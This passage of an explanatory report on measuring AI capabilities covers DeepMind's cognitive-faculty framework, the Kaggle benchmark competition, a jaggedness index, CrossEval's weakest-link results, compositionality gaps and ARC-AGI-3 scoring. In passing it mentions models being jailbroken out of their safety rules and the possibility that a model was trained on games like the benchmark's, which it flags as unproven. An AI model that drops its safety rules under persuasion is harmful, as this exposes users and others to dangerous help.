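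The paper doesn't specify how to combine task scores into a faculty score. One option is to add them up, and another is item response theory, which estimates question difficulty and test-taker ability together, much as the Epoch Capabilities Index does. The paper's three profiles describe hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues don't think existing benchmarks are good enough to produce reliable profiles of real systems, and they see large gaps in the coverage of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

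### Whether the composites measure integration

Burnell and colleagues recognise that tasks isolating one faculty can't show how well a system combines several, so they add problem solving and social cognition to measure this.

The basic faculties include some smaller combinations, such as working memory and prospective memory. Prospective memory is remembering to carry out a planned action when a cue arises, such as buying milk on reaching the shop. Under perception, DeepMind's researchers ask evaluators to test how well a system integrates each combination of senses, such as sight and hearing. They make no similar request for memory with planning, or for any other pair of faculties, so the remaining combinations are tested only through the two composite faculties.

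Their description of problem solving fits the Lisbon trip well. The system has to understand the problem, retrieve relevant knowledge (including similar past episodes), break the problem into smaller goals, plan a sequence of actions and carry it out. An assistant that did all of this after the airline cancelled the flight would find the remark about stairs and book a suitable room.

However, a test could cover the types of problem they list without including all these steps. The types are fluid reasoning, mathematics, algorithms, commonsense problems about time, space and causes, and the discovery of new knowledge. A set of maths problems would qualify, even though solving each one requires only the information in the question and general knowledge of mathematics. They cite Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult academic questions that a model answers one at a time, as an example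 of a useful existing benchmark for problem solving. System C could do very well on such questions, because none of them depends on something a user mentioned six weeks ago.

A low problem-solving score could also result from either poor integration or one weak faculty. The framework provides no way to distinguish the two, because it doesn't specify which faculties each task needs or what score to expect given the system's results on each faculty.

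The human sample could show what problem-solving score to expect from a system's other scores, since each person is tested on every faculty. Suppose, using invented figures, that memory, reasoning and executive functions correlate with one another at 0.5 and with problem solving at 0.6, and that all the scores are normally distributed. People at the 90th percentile on those three faculties would then be at about the 88th percentile for problem solving, on average. A system with the same three scores that was only at the 30th percentile for problem solving would score below more than 99% of the people who matched it on those three. That would be good evidence of poor integration, provided that the problem-solving tasks required all three faculties. Burnell and colleagues don't propose this analysis, but their protocol would produce the data for it.

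Google DeepMind's researchers say that cognitive tests can't replace evaluations of complete tasks in the setting where people will use a system. A company selling a travel assistant, for example, would still have to test it on cancelled trips. Those results would be separate from the cognitive profile, so an assistant with an excellent profile could still repeatedly book the wrong rooms.

### The Kaggle competition

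Google DeepMind tried to fill some of the gaps with a competition on Kaggle, a platform for data science contests. In their launch post, Burnell and colleagues invited new benchmarks in five tracks: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. The competition accepted entries from 17 March to 16 April 2026. Prizes totalled $200,000, with $10,000 for each of the top two entries in every track and $25,000 for each of the four best overall. Planning fell under the executive functions track, but memory, reasoning and problem solving had no track of their own.

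The winners' own accounts identify two of the 14 prizewinning benchmarks. Neither account gives overall model scores, so the discussion below covers what the benchmarks test and how particular models failed.

GAUGE won one of the four grand prizes, according to *Eros GenAI Researchers Win Grand Prize* (2026), a press release from Eros Innovation, which employs GAUGE's creators. The benchmark covers mathematics, logic and factual knowledge, and the team ran it on eight models from four families. It measures how accurately a model judges its own confidence, whether the model behaves differently when it is uncertain, and whether the two are connected. A model might correctly report that it is unsure and then answer anyway, when it should have declined. The travel assistant fails in a similar way with the remark about stairs. GAUGE's design is close to the definition of integration, because it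 measures an ability alone and then checks whether the model uses it.

Turn Bench, a set of simple turn-based games, won a prize in the executive functions track. One of its two creators describes it in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*. In the farm games, the player chooses each turn between gathering resources directly and spending several turns building a farm that produces them automatically. The goal changes partway through, which may make the original strategy a bad one. In the battle games, the player has three creatures and must learn by experiment which are effective against which opponents. In some versions, the effectiveness rules change during the game.

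In one game, Anthropic's Claude Haiku spent five days building a farm that it could no longer finish in time. It wrote that this had been a critical mistake, then "I must finish what I started", and kept building. This suggests that testing only whether Haiku could spot the error would have overestimated it. In a battle game, Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba, found an ideal match on its third turn but kept testing the others. It settled on a strategy around turn 13, just as the rules reversed, and then didn't explore again. The benchmark's creator selected these individual games, so they don't show how often such failures happen.

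The creator's five human testers found the battle games trivial. This is a useful check that the tasks are easy for people, but five testers are far from the large, representative sample described in the protocol.

Other Kaggle benchmarks give a rough idea of the scores, though nothing indicates that they won prizes. *Prajna-Bench* (2026), an entry in the metacognition track, tested seven models on 100 items, with three runs each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first with 0.58, followed by GPT-5.4 with 0.53, and Google's small open model Gemma-3-27B came last with 0.30. Placing these models on a cognitive profile would require human scores on the same items. *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) describes an entry in the executive functions track that tests planning by asking for shift schedules and comparing them with a computed optimum. This makes scoring straightforward, but the optimum isn't a human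 baseline either. In *The Metacognitive Probe*, Oliveira (2026) presents another Kaggle benchmark, with five measures of how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, and warns that it isn't a validated scale of metacognition.

The quality of the judging is uncertain. The nocode.tech opinion article *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind* repeats complaints on the forum Hacker News that an AI had written one of the grand-prize entries. The article doesn't name the entry or provide evidence, and an AI-written entry could still contain sound tasks. An independent audit of the winning benchmarks, which the protocol would require anyway, would be a better test of the judging.

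### How the jaggedness index works

In February 2026 Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, spoke of AI's "jagged intelligence". Models that had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad could still make elementary mathematical mistakes, and he said developers would have to fix such inconsistencies before reaching AGI, according to Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026). The jaggedness paper, published a few weeks earlier, tries to quantify this unevenness.

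The first step is to convert each score into a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the system is above or below the human average. For task *i*, let *x*<sub>i</sub> be the system's score, *μ*<sub>i</sub> the human average and *σ*<sub>i</sub> the standard deviation of human scores. The clipped z-score is

*z*<sub>i</sub> = max(−*C*, min(*C*, (*x*<sub>i</sub> − *μ*<sub>i</sub>) / *σ*<sub>i</sub>))

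The limit *C*, for example 3, stops one extremely superhuman skill from dominating the result. Morris and colleagues admit that the limit is somewhat arbitrary, and suggest tying it to a meaningful human level, such as the 99.9th percentile, which is a z-score of about 3.1. The list of z-scores is the jaggedness profile. The jaggedness index *J* is the standard deviation of those scores across *N* tasks, where *z̄* is their average:

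*J* = √((1/*N*) Σ (*z*<sub>i</sub> − *z̄*)²)

The index runs from 0 to *C*. Individual people are uneven too, so the baseline is an average over many people. A system with the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses as that average counts as smooth.

The paper illustrates the calculation with two of Google's 2025 models. The mathematics test is AIME 2025, a contest for strong American school students. The visual reasoning test is ARC-AGI-1, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-2.

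| | Human average (standard deviation) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, out of 15 | 6.24 (3.5) | 13.20, *z* = 1.99 | 14.25, *z* = 2.29 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% (22.8) | 41%, *z* = −1.02 | 75%, *z* = 0.47 |
| Average *z* | | 0.49 | 1.38 |
| Jaggedness index *J* | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, the index is half the distance between the z-scores. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, that is (1.99 + 1.02) / 2, or 1.50 using unrounded z-scores. Gemini 3 Pro improved on both tasks but much more on the puzzles, so its index fell to 0.91. Morris and colleagues present this as an illustration of the method, don't endorse the two benchmarks, and leave measuring real models to future research.

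The example also shows how much the baseline matters. The AIME average comes from contestants, whom the paper treats as experts, while the ARC-AGI-1 average comes from people without special expertise. Ordinary adults would do far worse than contestants on AIME, so if they were the baseline for both tasks, both models would probably reach the limit of 3 in mathematics. The indices would then be 2.01 and 1.26, about a third higher.

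Morris and colleagues see uses for both kinds of baseline. Scores for average adults are easier to obtain, but experts are the better comparison for skills that could affect safety or the economy, such as finding weaknesses in software. Either choice is reasonable, but an index shouldn't mix them without disclosure, because it would then measure differences between the groups of people as well as unevenness in the system.

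A system with full marks on both tests would still have an index of 0.47. Its z-scores would be 2.50 and 1.57, because full marks in the contest are further above the human average than full marks on the puzzles. Gemini 3 Pro, however, could reach an index of zero if its AIME score fell to about 7.9. A falling index is therefore an improvement only if the average z-score isn't also falling, so the two should be reported together.

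A system that is equally weak at everything also gets a perfect score of 0. Morris and colleagues point out that a smooth system can be better or worse than people, as long as the difference is the same for every ability. The index measures how balanced a system's abilities are, regardless of how strong they are or how well the system combines them. Suppose that people average 75% on each of the separate tests of reasoning, memory and planning, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The invented system B scores 95, 35 and 92, so its index is 1.84. The invented system C scores 85 on all three, so its index is 0, but it solves only 25% of joint tasks, compared with B's 30%. A system that scored 40 on all three would also have an index of 0.

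### Why report a profile

Morris and colleagues intend the index mainly for testing hypotheses and tracking changes between generations of a model. For most other purposes they recommend the full profile, because two systems with the same index can be dangerous in different ways. One might be very persuasive but often factually wrong, while another might be skilled at cyberattacks but easy to jailbreak (users can talk it out of its safety rules). These dangers call for different responses, and the index alone doesn't show which response is needed.

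Profiles could also help users, who may overestimate what else a system can do after seeing it do something impressive. The traveller might trust the assistant with her whole trip because it once explained a tax form well. If its profile showed a weakness in memory, she would have a reason to repeat the remark about stairs. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that profiles may confuse some people, and that the unevenness users experience may differ from what benchmarks show because some people write better prompts than others.

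The choice of categories depends on the reader. Cognitive theories list ten to twenty broad abilities, few enough for a short public report, but users may not know what a low score on one means in practice. Practical skills such as coding or writing are easier to understand, but one European list contains about 14,000 of them. Categories based on the tasks people use AI for may suit policymakers, but they can only capture effects that have already begun.

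Their argument about catastrophic risk goes further than the profile can support. They write that complex harmful acts, such as planning a biological attack, require integrating reasoning, coding and specialist knowledge. They suggest that a higher and smoother floor, meaning a higher level across a system's weakest abilities, may signal that it can carry out complex plans. A higher floor removes one obstacle, since a system can't combine abilities it lacks. But C has a high, smooth floor and fails three-quarters of its joint tasks. A safety evaluator who relied on the floor could overestimate such a system, and might also miss a later improvement in integration that made it much more capable without changing its profile.

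### Whether human faculties fit AI systems

Both papers use categories that researchers developed for people, and an AI system's abilities may not divide up the same way. Morris and colleagues call this an "anthropomorphization trap", because evaluators who test only human-like abilities may overlook important abilities that people don't have. The creator of Turn Bench, whose prize was for measuring cognitive abilities, finds it odd to say that language models have any. He accepts that their behaviour can resemble what such abilities produce in people, but thinks their internal workings don't resemble people's.

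Burnell and colleagues concede that some aspects of human cognition probably don't matter for AI systems, and that some AI systems probably have processes with no human equivalent. They reply that their list is a practical starting point, which they expect to revise, and that it describes what a system can accomplish without assuming how. For example, they ask how well a system keeps track of information over time instead of dividing memory into short-term and long-term stores, because those mechanisms are specific to the brain.

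Burnell and colleagues have already added text perception as a separate ability, because language models take in text differently from people. People take it in through another sense, usually sight, whereas a language model receives it directly as tokens, the units into which software splits the text. They propose that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it on a page.

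Their reply works well for deciding whether a system can do what people can. If the assistant can't remember a remark for six weeks, it lacks an ability most people have, whatever the mechanism. The reply is less convincing for diagnosing why a system fails. A low score for executive functions explains a failed plan only if the tests measure something the system also uses when it plans a real trip. Psychologists have decades of evidence linking test results to people's performance at work, but Turn Bench's creator notes that little such evidence exists for language models and that his own benchmark doesn't provide it.

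*Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests* (2025) reports early evidence from correlations between models' results on cognitive tests, standard benchmarks and interactive games. Causal and logical reasoning correlated with both benchmarks and games, while executive functions and social skills correlated more with games. If that holds for newer models, evaluators of planning should rely more on interactive tasks than on sets of questions. The paper recommends tests inspired by human assessment but designed for language models.

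However, playing a game is very different from doing a week of work. Burnell and colleagues say researchers still need to show how each faculty relates to performance on practical tasks.

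## CrossEval and the weakest-link finding

A profile of separate scores can't measure how well a system combines its abilities, so some researchers test combinations directly. In *Law of the Weakest Link*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested pairs of capabilities with a benchmark called CrossEval. They found that a model's score on a pair was usually close to its score on the weaker of the two capabilities, or lower. The models date from 2024, so the scores are out of date. The harder question of what score a model should get on a pair if it combines the two capabilities perfectly applies equally to newer systems.

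### How the experiment worked

The seven single capabilities are English, Spanish, reasoning, coding, image recognition, tool use and long context (working with texts of 16,000 to 128,000 tokens). The researchers combined them into seven pairs, chosen partly because they are common in real users' requests. For example, answering whether rainfall in Tokyo has risen over the past ten years requires both a web search and some analysis.

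Each of the 14 sets has 100 prompts, for 1,400 in total. Most prompts have no single correct answer, so the researchers collected three sample responses to each one, and two experts rated every response from 1 to 5. In a pilot, the experts gave the same rating only 34% of the time. After the researchers clarified the guidelines over several rounds, the experts agreed on 55% of the full set, which is reasonable for a five-point scale.

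OpenAI's GPT-4o then graded the answers of 17 models, using the three rated responses to each prompt as examples. To check this judge, the researchers had it rate responses that the experts had already rated, with the other two responses to the same prompt as examples. Its ratings correlated at 0.70 with the experts' average, compared with 0.58 without examples. The correlation was 0.50 for English and 0.78 for image recognition with reasoning, so some of the 14 scores are more trustworthy than others.

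On a scale of 1 to 100, the models averaged 65.72 on single capabilities and 58.67 on pairs. These correspond to ratings of about 3.6 and 3.3 out of 5. Zhong and colleagues then looked at the 58 cases where a model's two single scores differed by more than three points, which let them call one capability weaker. In 38 cases the paired score was below both single scores. In the other 20 it fell between them, nearer the weaker. (A count from their published table gives 37 and 21, which doesn't affect the argument.)

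### Differences between the pairs

The drop from 65.72 to 58.67 is a poor measure of how much performance models lose when they combine capabilities, because the two averages weight the capabilities differently. English, one of the easier capabilities, isn't in any pair. Tool use, by far the hardest, is one of the seven single capabilities but appears in two of the seven pairs.

Comparing each paired score with the weaker of its two single scores is more informative. The table below does this using the published scores. The last column covers every model with all three scores, even if its two single scores were close.

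| Pair | Below both parts | Between, nearer the weaker | Average distance from the weaker part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long context and coding | 11 | 0 | −8.9 |
| Image recognition and reasoning | 7 | 1 | −5.0 |
| Spanish and reasoning | 8 | 5 | −1.3 |
| Spanish and image recognition | 7 | 5 | −0.6 |
| Coding and reasoning | 4 | 4 | +0.3 |
| Tool use and reasoning | 0 | 3 | +2.7 |
| Tool use and coding | 0 | 3 | +4.1 |

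Most of the large losses come from two pairs, long context with coding and image recognition with reasoning. Of the 37 combined scores that are lower than both single scores, 19 are at least three points below the weaker one, and these two pairs account for 14 of the 19. The other 18 are less than three points below it, and three points is the margin that Zhong and colleagues require before they treat two single scores as different. Even that margin is small if a model's ratings vary by about one point from prompt to prompt, which is a guess, because an average over 100 prompts would then have a standard error of about 2.5 points on the 100-point scale.

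Three models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B) scored higher on coding and reasoning combined than on either alone. These results are not among the 58 cases because each model's separate coding and reasoning scores were within three points of each other.

The two pairs with large losses may simply contain harder tasks. In the long-context prompts, the model summarizes books, legal documents and transcripts, or answers questions about them. In the coding prompts, it writes, explains or debugs code. The prompts that combine the two involve whole code repositories, system logs and programming manuals. A model could be bad at navigating a repository without having general difficulty combining long texts with code.

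Zhong and colleagues tried to prevent this by making every set 10% easy, 30% medium and 60% hard prompts. But "hard" means something different for each capability. An English prompt counts as hard if it makes five or more demands or needs expert knowledge, while an image prompt can count as hard if it requires identifying five or more things in a cluttered picture. All four Claude models scored slightly higher on the hard prompts than on the medium ones, so the labels are only a rough guide. Demand ratings like those in ADeLe would match difficulty better. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that making different capabilities truly comparable needs more research.

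The result also depends somewhat on the judge. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded the answers instead, 48 cases had a clear difference between the parts. The paired score was below both parts in 24 of them, nearer the weaker part in 18, and nearer the stronger part in six, five of which were for coding with reasoning. Scores cluster around the weaker part under both judges, but the share below both parts falls from about two-thirds to half with Claude.

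### Strengthening one capability at a time

If the weaker of two capabilities limits a model's performance on tasks that need both, improving it should help more than improving the stronger one. Zhong and colleagues tested this on Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash without retraining them. GPT-4o went through a model's 100 graded answers for one capability and built up a list of at most ten pieces of advice, such as checking each step of a derivation. The researchers added the list to the model's instructions and tested the model again.

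Advice on image recognition raised Haiku's image score by 3.71 points, lowered its reasoning score by 1.36, and raised its combined score by 4.58. Advice on reasoning raised its reasoning score by 2.85, lowered its image score by 0.99, and lowered its combined score by 3.46. In ten of the 18 such comparisons across both models, one ability improved while the other got worse. The combined score moved in the same direction as the weaker ability in nine of those ten.

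That is less impressive than it looks, because image recognition was the weaker part in all ten. Five of the ten combine Spanish with image recognition, and their prompts are translations of the image-recognition prompts. A model that gets better at questions about pictures will probably get better at the same questions in Spanish, whether or not a law of the weakest link holds.

The advice wasn't very selective either. Advice on Spanish lowered Gemini's Spanish score by about one point and raised its image score by five. Since GPT-4o had written the advice from answers to the benchmark's own prompts, some of the gains may not carry over to new prompts.

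In the one exception, advice on image recognition raised Gemini's image score from 56.81 to 63.00, while its reasoning score fell from 63.25 to 59.91. The lower of the two scores was about three points higher than before, yet the score for the pair stayed at about 52. Something other than the two single capabilities was limiting Gemini on those prompts. It could have been poor integration or harder pictures, and CrossEval can't distinguish the two.

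### What score to expect if nothing is lost

A paired score is only disappointing relative to some expectation. Suppose a joint task has two parts, and a system completes the task whenever it gets both parts right. Nothing is then lost in combining them. Let *p* be its success rate on the first part and *q* its success rate on the second. The chance of getting both right is

P(both) = *p* × P(second right, given first right)

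If success on one part is independent of success on the other, the last term is just *q*, and the expected joint success rate is *pq*. The earlier tables of invented systems used this product rule. With success rates of 0.8 and 0.7, a system that combines the parts perfectly would score 0.56, which is lower than its score on either part. A score below both parts therefore doesn't necessarily mean that integration failed.

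The assumption of independence may be wrong, but there are limits that hold however the failures are related:

max(0, *p* + *q* − 1) ≤ P(both) ≤ min(*p*, *q*)

For example, a system might fail the first part of 20 out of 100 joint tasks and the second part of 30. If it never fails both parts of the same task, it fails 50 tasks and completes the other 50. If it also fails the second part of all 20 tasks where it fails the first, it fails only 30 tasks and completes 70. The joint success rate must therefore lie between 0.5 and 0.7.

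A joint success rate below 0.5 would be evidence of a problem, provided that the joint tasks are no harder than the component tests in other ways. A rate between 0.5 and 0.7 is compatible with either perfect combination or some loss. Confusing tasks often cause trouble for both parts at once. In that case, perfect combination would give more than 0.56, so a system that scored exactly 0.56 would be losing something. The evaluator can tell whether there is a loss only by testing both parts of the same tasks.

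The upper limit also changes how to interpret the weakest-link finding. If a task needs both capabilities, the joint success rate can't be higher than the success rate on the weaker one. For success rates, then, the weakest-link pattern follows from arithmetic, and a system whose joint score equals its score on the weaker capability is combining the two as well as it can.

CrossEval's scores fit this reasoning only loosely, because they are averages of quality ratings. A rating of 3 out of 5 doesn't mean that a task is completed half the time, and a judge can give partial credit to an answer that gets one part right. When the scores are read as percentages, all 81 paired scores for which both component scores are known are higher than the product rule predicts. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, scored about 69 on both long context and coding, which gives a product of 48. It scored 55 on the pair,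 well below its score on either part but still above the product. The product rule would be more applicable if Zhong and colleagues had also published the share of responses that were good enough, for instance those rated 4 or higher.

### Spanish with reasoning

The best-matched pair avoids most of these problems. The prompts for Spanish with reasoning are the 100 reasoning prompts translated into Spanish, so the tasks are equally difficult apart from the language. The table shows eight of the 17 models.

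| Model | Reasoning | Same prompts in Spanish | Change | Spanish alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.84 | 73.52 | +0.68 | 78.10 |
| o1-preview | 82.30 | 80.70 | −1.60 | 79.64 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66.22 | 67.33 | +1.11 | 74.01 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 71.54 | 70.55 | −0.99 | 76.12 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 63.25 | 65.10 | +1.85 | 70.05 |
| Reka Edge | 45.30 | 40.97 | −4.33 | 52.48 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.97 | 46.42 | −7.55 | 55.70 |
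| Llama 3.1 405B | 69.31 | 64.48 | −4.83 | 72.59 |

Five of the 17 models did slightly better in Spanish, eight lost less than three points, and the other four, Reka Edge and the three Llama models, lost more than three. The average change was −1.6. Most of the losses are too small to matter, although Zhong and colleagues are right that the models underperform here in most cases. Several of these small losses, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet's of just under one point, still count towards the 38 scores below both parts.

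Llama 3.1 405B is the most plausible case of a real loss from combining abilities. On general requests, it scored almost as well in Spanish (72.59) as in English (73.52), but it reasoned noticeably worse in Spanish. For the smallest Llama model, weak Spanish is enough to explain the loss, since it scored eight points lower in Spanish than in English on general requests.

The loss is small for most models when the tasks are properly matched, but it may not be small for every pair of abilities. Reading a question in another language is easy to combine with reasoning, because the model can understand the question first and then reason as usual. An assistant rearranging a trip has to go back and forth between what it remembers and what it plans, and good results in Spanish are weak evidence that it can do that well.

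### The compositionality gap

The compositionality gap, which Press and colleagues introduced in 2022, is a more direct measure. It counts only the questions where a model gets both steps right separately but the combined question wrong. One task in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* asks for the birth year of a book's author. The question counts towards the gap if a model can name the author and give that person's birth year, but gives the wrong year when asked about the book. It doesn't count if the model fails because it doesn't know who wrote the book.

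Press and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3 models on questions of this kind about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. The models often failed the combined questions even when they could answer each step. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises later research into the cause. Even when a model correctly retrieves the linking fact, here the author's name, the later layers of the network often don't use it.

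The gap needs no assumption about independence, because it uses the results for both steps of the same question. Researchers calculate it in two ways, however. Let *J* mean that both steps are right separately, and *C* that the combined answer is right. *AgentCoMa*, the benchmark that combines a commonsense step with an arithmetic one, subtracts one success rate from the other:

P(*J*) − P(*C*) = P(*J* and not *C*) − P(*C* and not *J*)

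The first term on the right is the gap as defined above. The second covers questions where the model answered the whole question correctly despite failing a step, perhaps by luck or a shortcut. Subtracting it makes the gap look smaller. The average gap of 29 points reported earlier for 16 models in *AgentCoMa* is a difference of this kind. But the models got both steps right in about three-quarters of the failures, so the gap by the stricter count is roughly 37%.

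*AgentCoMa* is also a good test of the product rule. One question lists a power drill, six hammers, three extension cords, a leaf blower and seven screwdrivers, and asks how many items go into a cabinet for electrical tools. The separate steps are identifying the electrical tools and adding up the numbers once the tools are known. For each of the 16 models, multiplying its success rates on the two kinds of step predicts, to within about two points, how often it got both steps right, so independence is a very good assumption for these steps.

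All 16 models had combined scores at least 16 points below the minimum implied by their scores on the two steps, however their errors on the two steps overlapped. Llama 3.3 70B got 93.9% of the first steps and 96.1% of the second steps right, so its combined score should have been at least 90%, but it was 73.3%. Unlike CrossEval's results, this shortfall can't be explained by the models' performance on the parts.

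Harder questions are also an unlikely explanation. Adding the irrelevant numbers to the commonsense questions lowered scores only moderately, so the longer text isn't the main cause. People did no worse on the combined questions than on the separate steps. They got 83% of the combined questions right and both steps right on 79%. Different people answered the steps and the combined questions, which may explain why the second figure is lower. The researchers also examined neurons in two small models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the neurons that mattered for the combined questions overlapped by 39% with those for the arithmetic step and by only 3% with those for the commonsense step. The model seems to have treated the combined questions as plain arithmetic, though two small models are limited evidence.

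On Bamboogle, a set of factual two-step questions by Press and colleagues, the same 16 models got both steps right 53% of the time and the combination right 52% of the time. On a set of two-step arithmetic problems, the gap was below 1%. These models had mostly stopped failing to combine two steps of the same kind, at least when they could write out their reasoning, but they still failed to combine steps of different kinds. This is discouraging for tasks that mix memory, reasoning and planning, because those abilities differ at least as much as commonsense and arithmetic do.

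### Tests of reasoning models

Researchers have also used both measures on longer problems. *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (2024) chained pairs of school maths problems so that the answer to the first became a number in the second. It took the product of the two success rates as the expected score, and most models scored well below that. The paper attributes this to poor reasoning on the second problem and distraction by the extra text, not to the models having seen the original problems in training.

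*R-Horizon* (2025) tested reasoning models on longer chains and found that their scores fell further below the theoretical accuracy as the number of problems grew. The theoretical accuracy also falls, because by the product rule a model that solves 90% of problems separately should complete only 59% of chains of five and 35% of chains of ten. The models often stopped after answering only some of the problems, and they didn't adjust how long they thought to the length of the chain. On more than half of the problems, they didn't check back over earlier parts of the chain. These look like failures to manage a long task, which is closer to planning than to arithmetic.

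Translation causes more trouble in factual questions than it did in CrossEval. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) tested models on two-step questions in a multilingual setting and found that they failed up to 18% of them despite answering both sub-questions correctly. It also found correct final answers that didn't depend on correct answers to the sub-questions, the second term in the formula above.

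*Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* probably has the most demanding test so far, which sorts failures by how much help the model needs to solve the problem. A model first attempts a maths problem alone, then with a list of the intermediate steps, and finally with the list and the answers to those steps. A failure counts towards the composition gap only if the model can solve every listed step separately but still fails the whole problem when given the steps and their answers. Providing the answers matters because the test counts a step as solved if the model gets it right once in eight attempts. Without them, a model that was unreliable at three steps could easily fail to get all three right in the same attempt.

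In one example, Qwen3-8B, which wasn't one of the six models in the main comparison, solved both steps of a problem in all eight attempts. It still failed the whole problem all eight times when given the answers to both steps. With the same help, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b solved the whole problem six times out of eight. The composition gap was the largest category of failure for all six models in the main comparison. But the shares of 33–48% reported earlier come from problems chosen because one of the six, the base version of Qwen3-8B, had solved the steps but not the whole in an initial screening. The shares would probably be lower on ordinary problems.

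The first kind of help, the list of steps, is in effect a plan. On its own, it was enough for the model to solve 7–12% of the problems, in cases where the model could already do every step. In a separate test on 38 competition problems that Qwen3-8B had failed, the model solved 17 when given the right list, and five when given either a list from a different problem or general advice to break the problem down. So, at least for that model, part of what looks like weak reasoning is the lack of a plan.

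None of these results comes from a frontier model released in 2026. *AgentCoMa* found no advantage for reasoning models, but most of the ones it tested were small open models. The gap in today's best systems could be much smaller, and nobody seems to have published a measurement.

### What CrossEval leaves out

CrossEval tests neither planning nor memory across sessions. Every prompt is a single message, so the model never has to recall something from an earlier conversation or revise a plan when circumstances change. The closest CrossEval comes to testing memory is long context, where the model has to find relevant information in a long text. But the prompt contains all of that text, unlike the remark about stairs in the Lisbon trip.

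Long context with coding is still the pair most similar to using remembered information in reasoning, and it has the largest shortfall of the seven. That may be a coincidence, because the three sets of tasks are built so differently. A fair comparison would use the same repositories for all three tests. The model would first find the relevant lines in a repository, then fix a fault with those lines supplied, and finally do both without help. If it completed fewer of the full tasks than the lower limit, the shortfall would be hard to attribute to either part.

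## ARC-AGI-3 and other long tasks that need memory and planning

In a long interactive task, unlike in CrossEval, a system's earlier decisions affect the situations it faces later. It has to use what it learns on the tenth move when planning the sixtieth, and one lapse of memory, reasoning or planning can spoil everything that follows. The harness also matters more, because it determines how much of the early part the model can still see later. For example, in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games, with one harness and 99.9% with another.

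### How a game works

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 games, of which 110 are private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, a move means pressing one of five keys, undoing the last move or clicking on a cell. Nothing changes between moves, so quick reflexes don't help. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and nobody tells the player the goal.

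One of the games, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. A new player first has to explore by pressing keys to see what changes, and can then infer rules, such as which cells block the way. The player also has to guess the goal, and can confirm the guess only by finishing a level. After that, it makes sense to plan a route instead of trying moves, and to revise the plan when a frame doesn't match it. The first level of every game is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine the rules introduced earlier. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra played tu93 when it could write code. Astra first wrote a program for getting through the maze, then added one for combat and one for the patrols.

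A game like this is a joint task because the player needs reasoning to find the rules, planning to use them and memory to carry them from level to level. But the memory only has to last for one game. Human testers took a median of 7.4 minutes per attempt, whereas the traveller's remark about stairs was six weeks old.

### Scoring against human efficiency

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. This is what the foundation means when it says that humans can solve 100% of the games. For each level, the human baseline *h* is roughly the median number of moves among the testers who completed it. A system that completes the level in *a* moves scores

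*S* = min(1.15, *h* / *a*)²

The score for each level is the square of the ratio of human moves to the system's moves, so a system that takes twice as many moves as the human baseline scores 25%, and one that takes three times as many scores 11%. The foundation's text puts the maximum for a level at 115%, but its formula gives 132%. A cap on the score for the whole game limits the effect of this discrepancy. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level is worth one-fifteenth of the score and the last is worth a third, so a system that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 40%.

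To save money, the foundation stops a system once it has used five times the median number of moves humans need on a level. A completed level therefore scores at least 4%, and a system that would need more moves scores zero on that level. Only moves that reach the game count, so the score measures how much experience a system needs to learn a game, regardless of how much computation it uses.

Each level's median excludes testers who gave up on it, which makes the baseline more demanding. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games, which are the easier ones. OpenAI has an interest in the comparison, but the estimate is consistent with the scoring rule. A system that scores 62.7% may well be playing better than a typical person.

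### From 0.5% to 62.7% in six months

Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the models tested at release in March, with 0.50% on the semi-private set of 55 games that the foundation uses for official scores. (Reports from the time, such as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, give Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as the best, with 0.37%. In April the foundation revised its figures and replaced the original baseline, the second-best of the ten testers, with the easier one above.) The record then rose to 1.5% with Opus 4.8 and 7.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and Astra reached 62.7% in September with the standard harness. EconoTimes was still reporting Astra's two September scores on 28 October 2026, and nobody seems to have published a higher one since.

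Some of the rise may come from practice on similar games. *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, in The Decoder, points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by much less than it did on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. This is what one would expect if Opus 5 had been trained on similar games, but it doesn't prove that it was. The same doubt applies to Astra, which came later still.

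### Two harnesses, two scores

In the standard harness, Astra keeps only the notes it writes for itself. One of them reads "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", where P is the player's position and "empty" means the player is carrying nothing. The second harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, uses two features of OpenAI's software. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and when the conversation gets too long, it replaces the older part with a summary (compaction).

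ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six settings for how much the model reasons before it answers:

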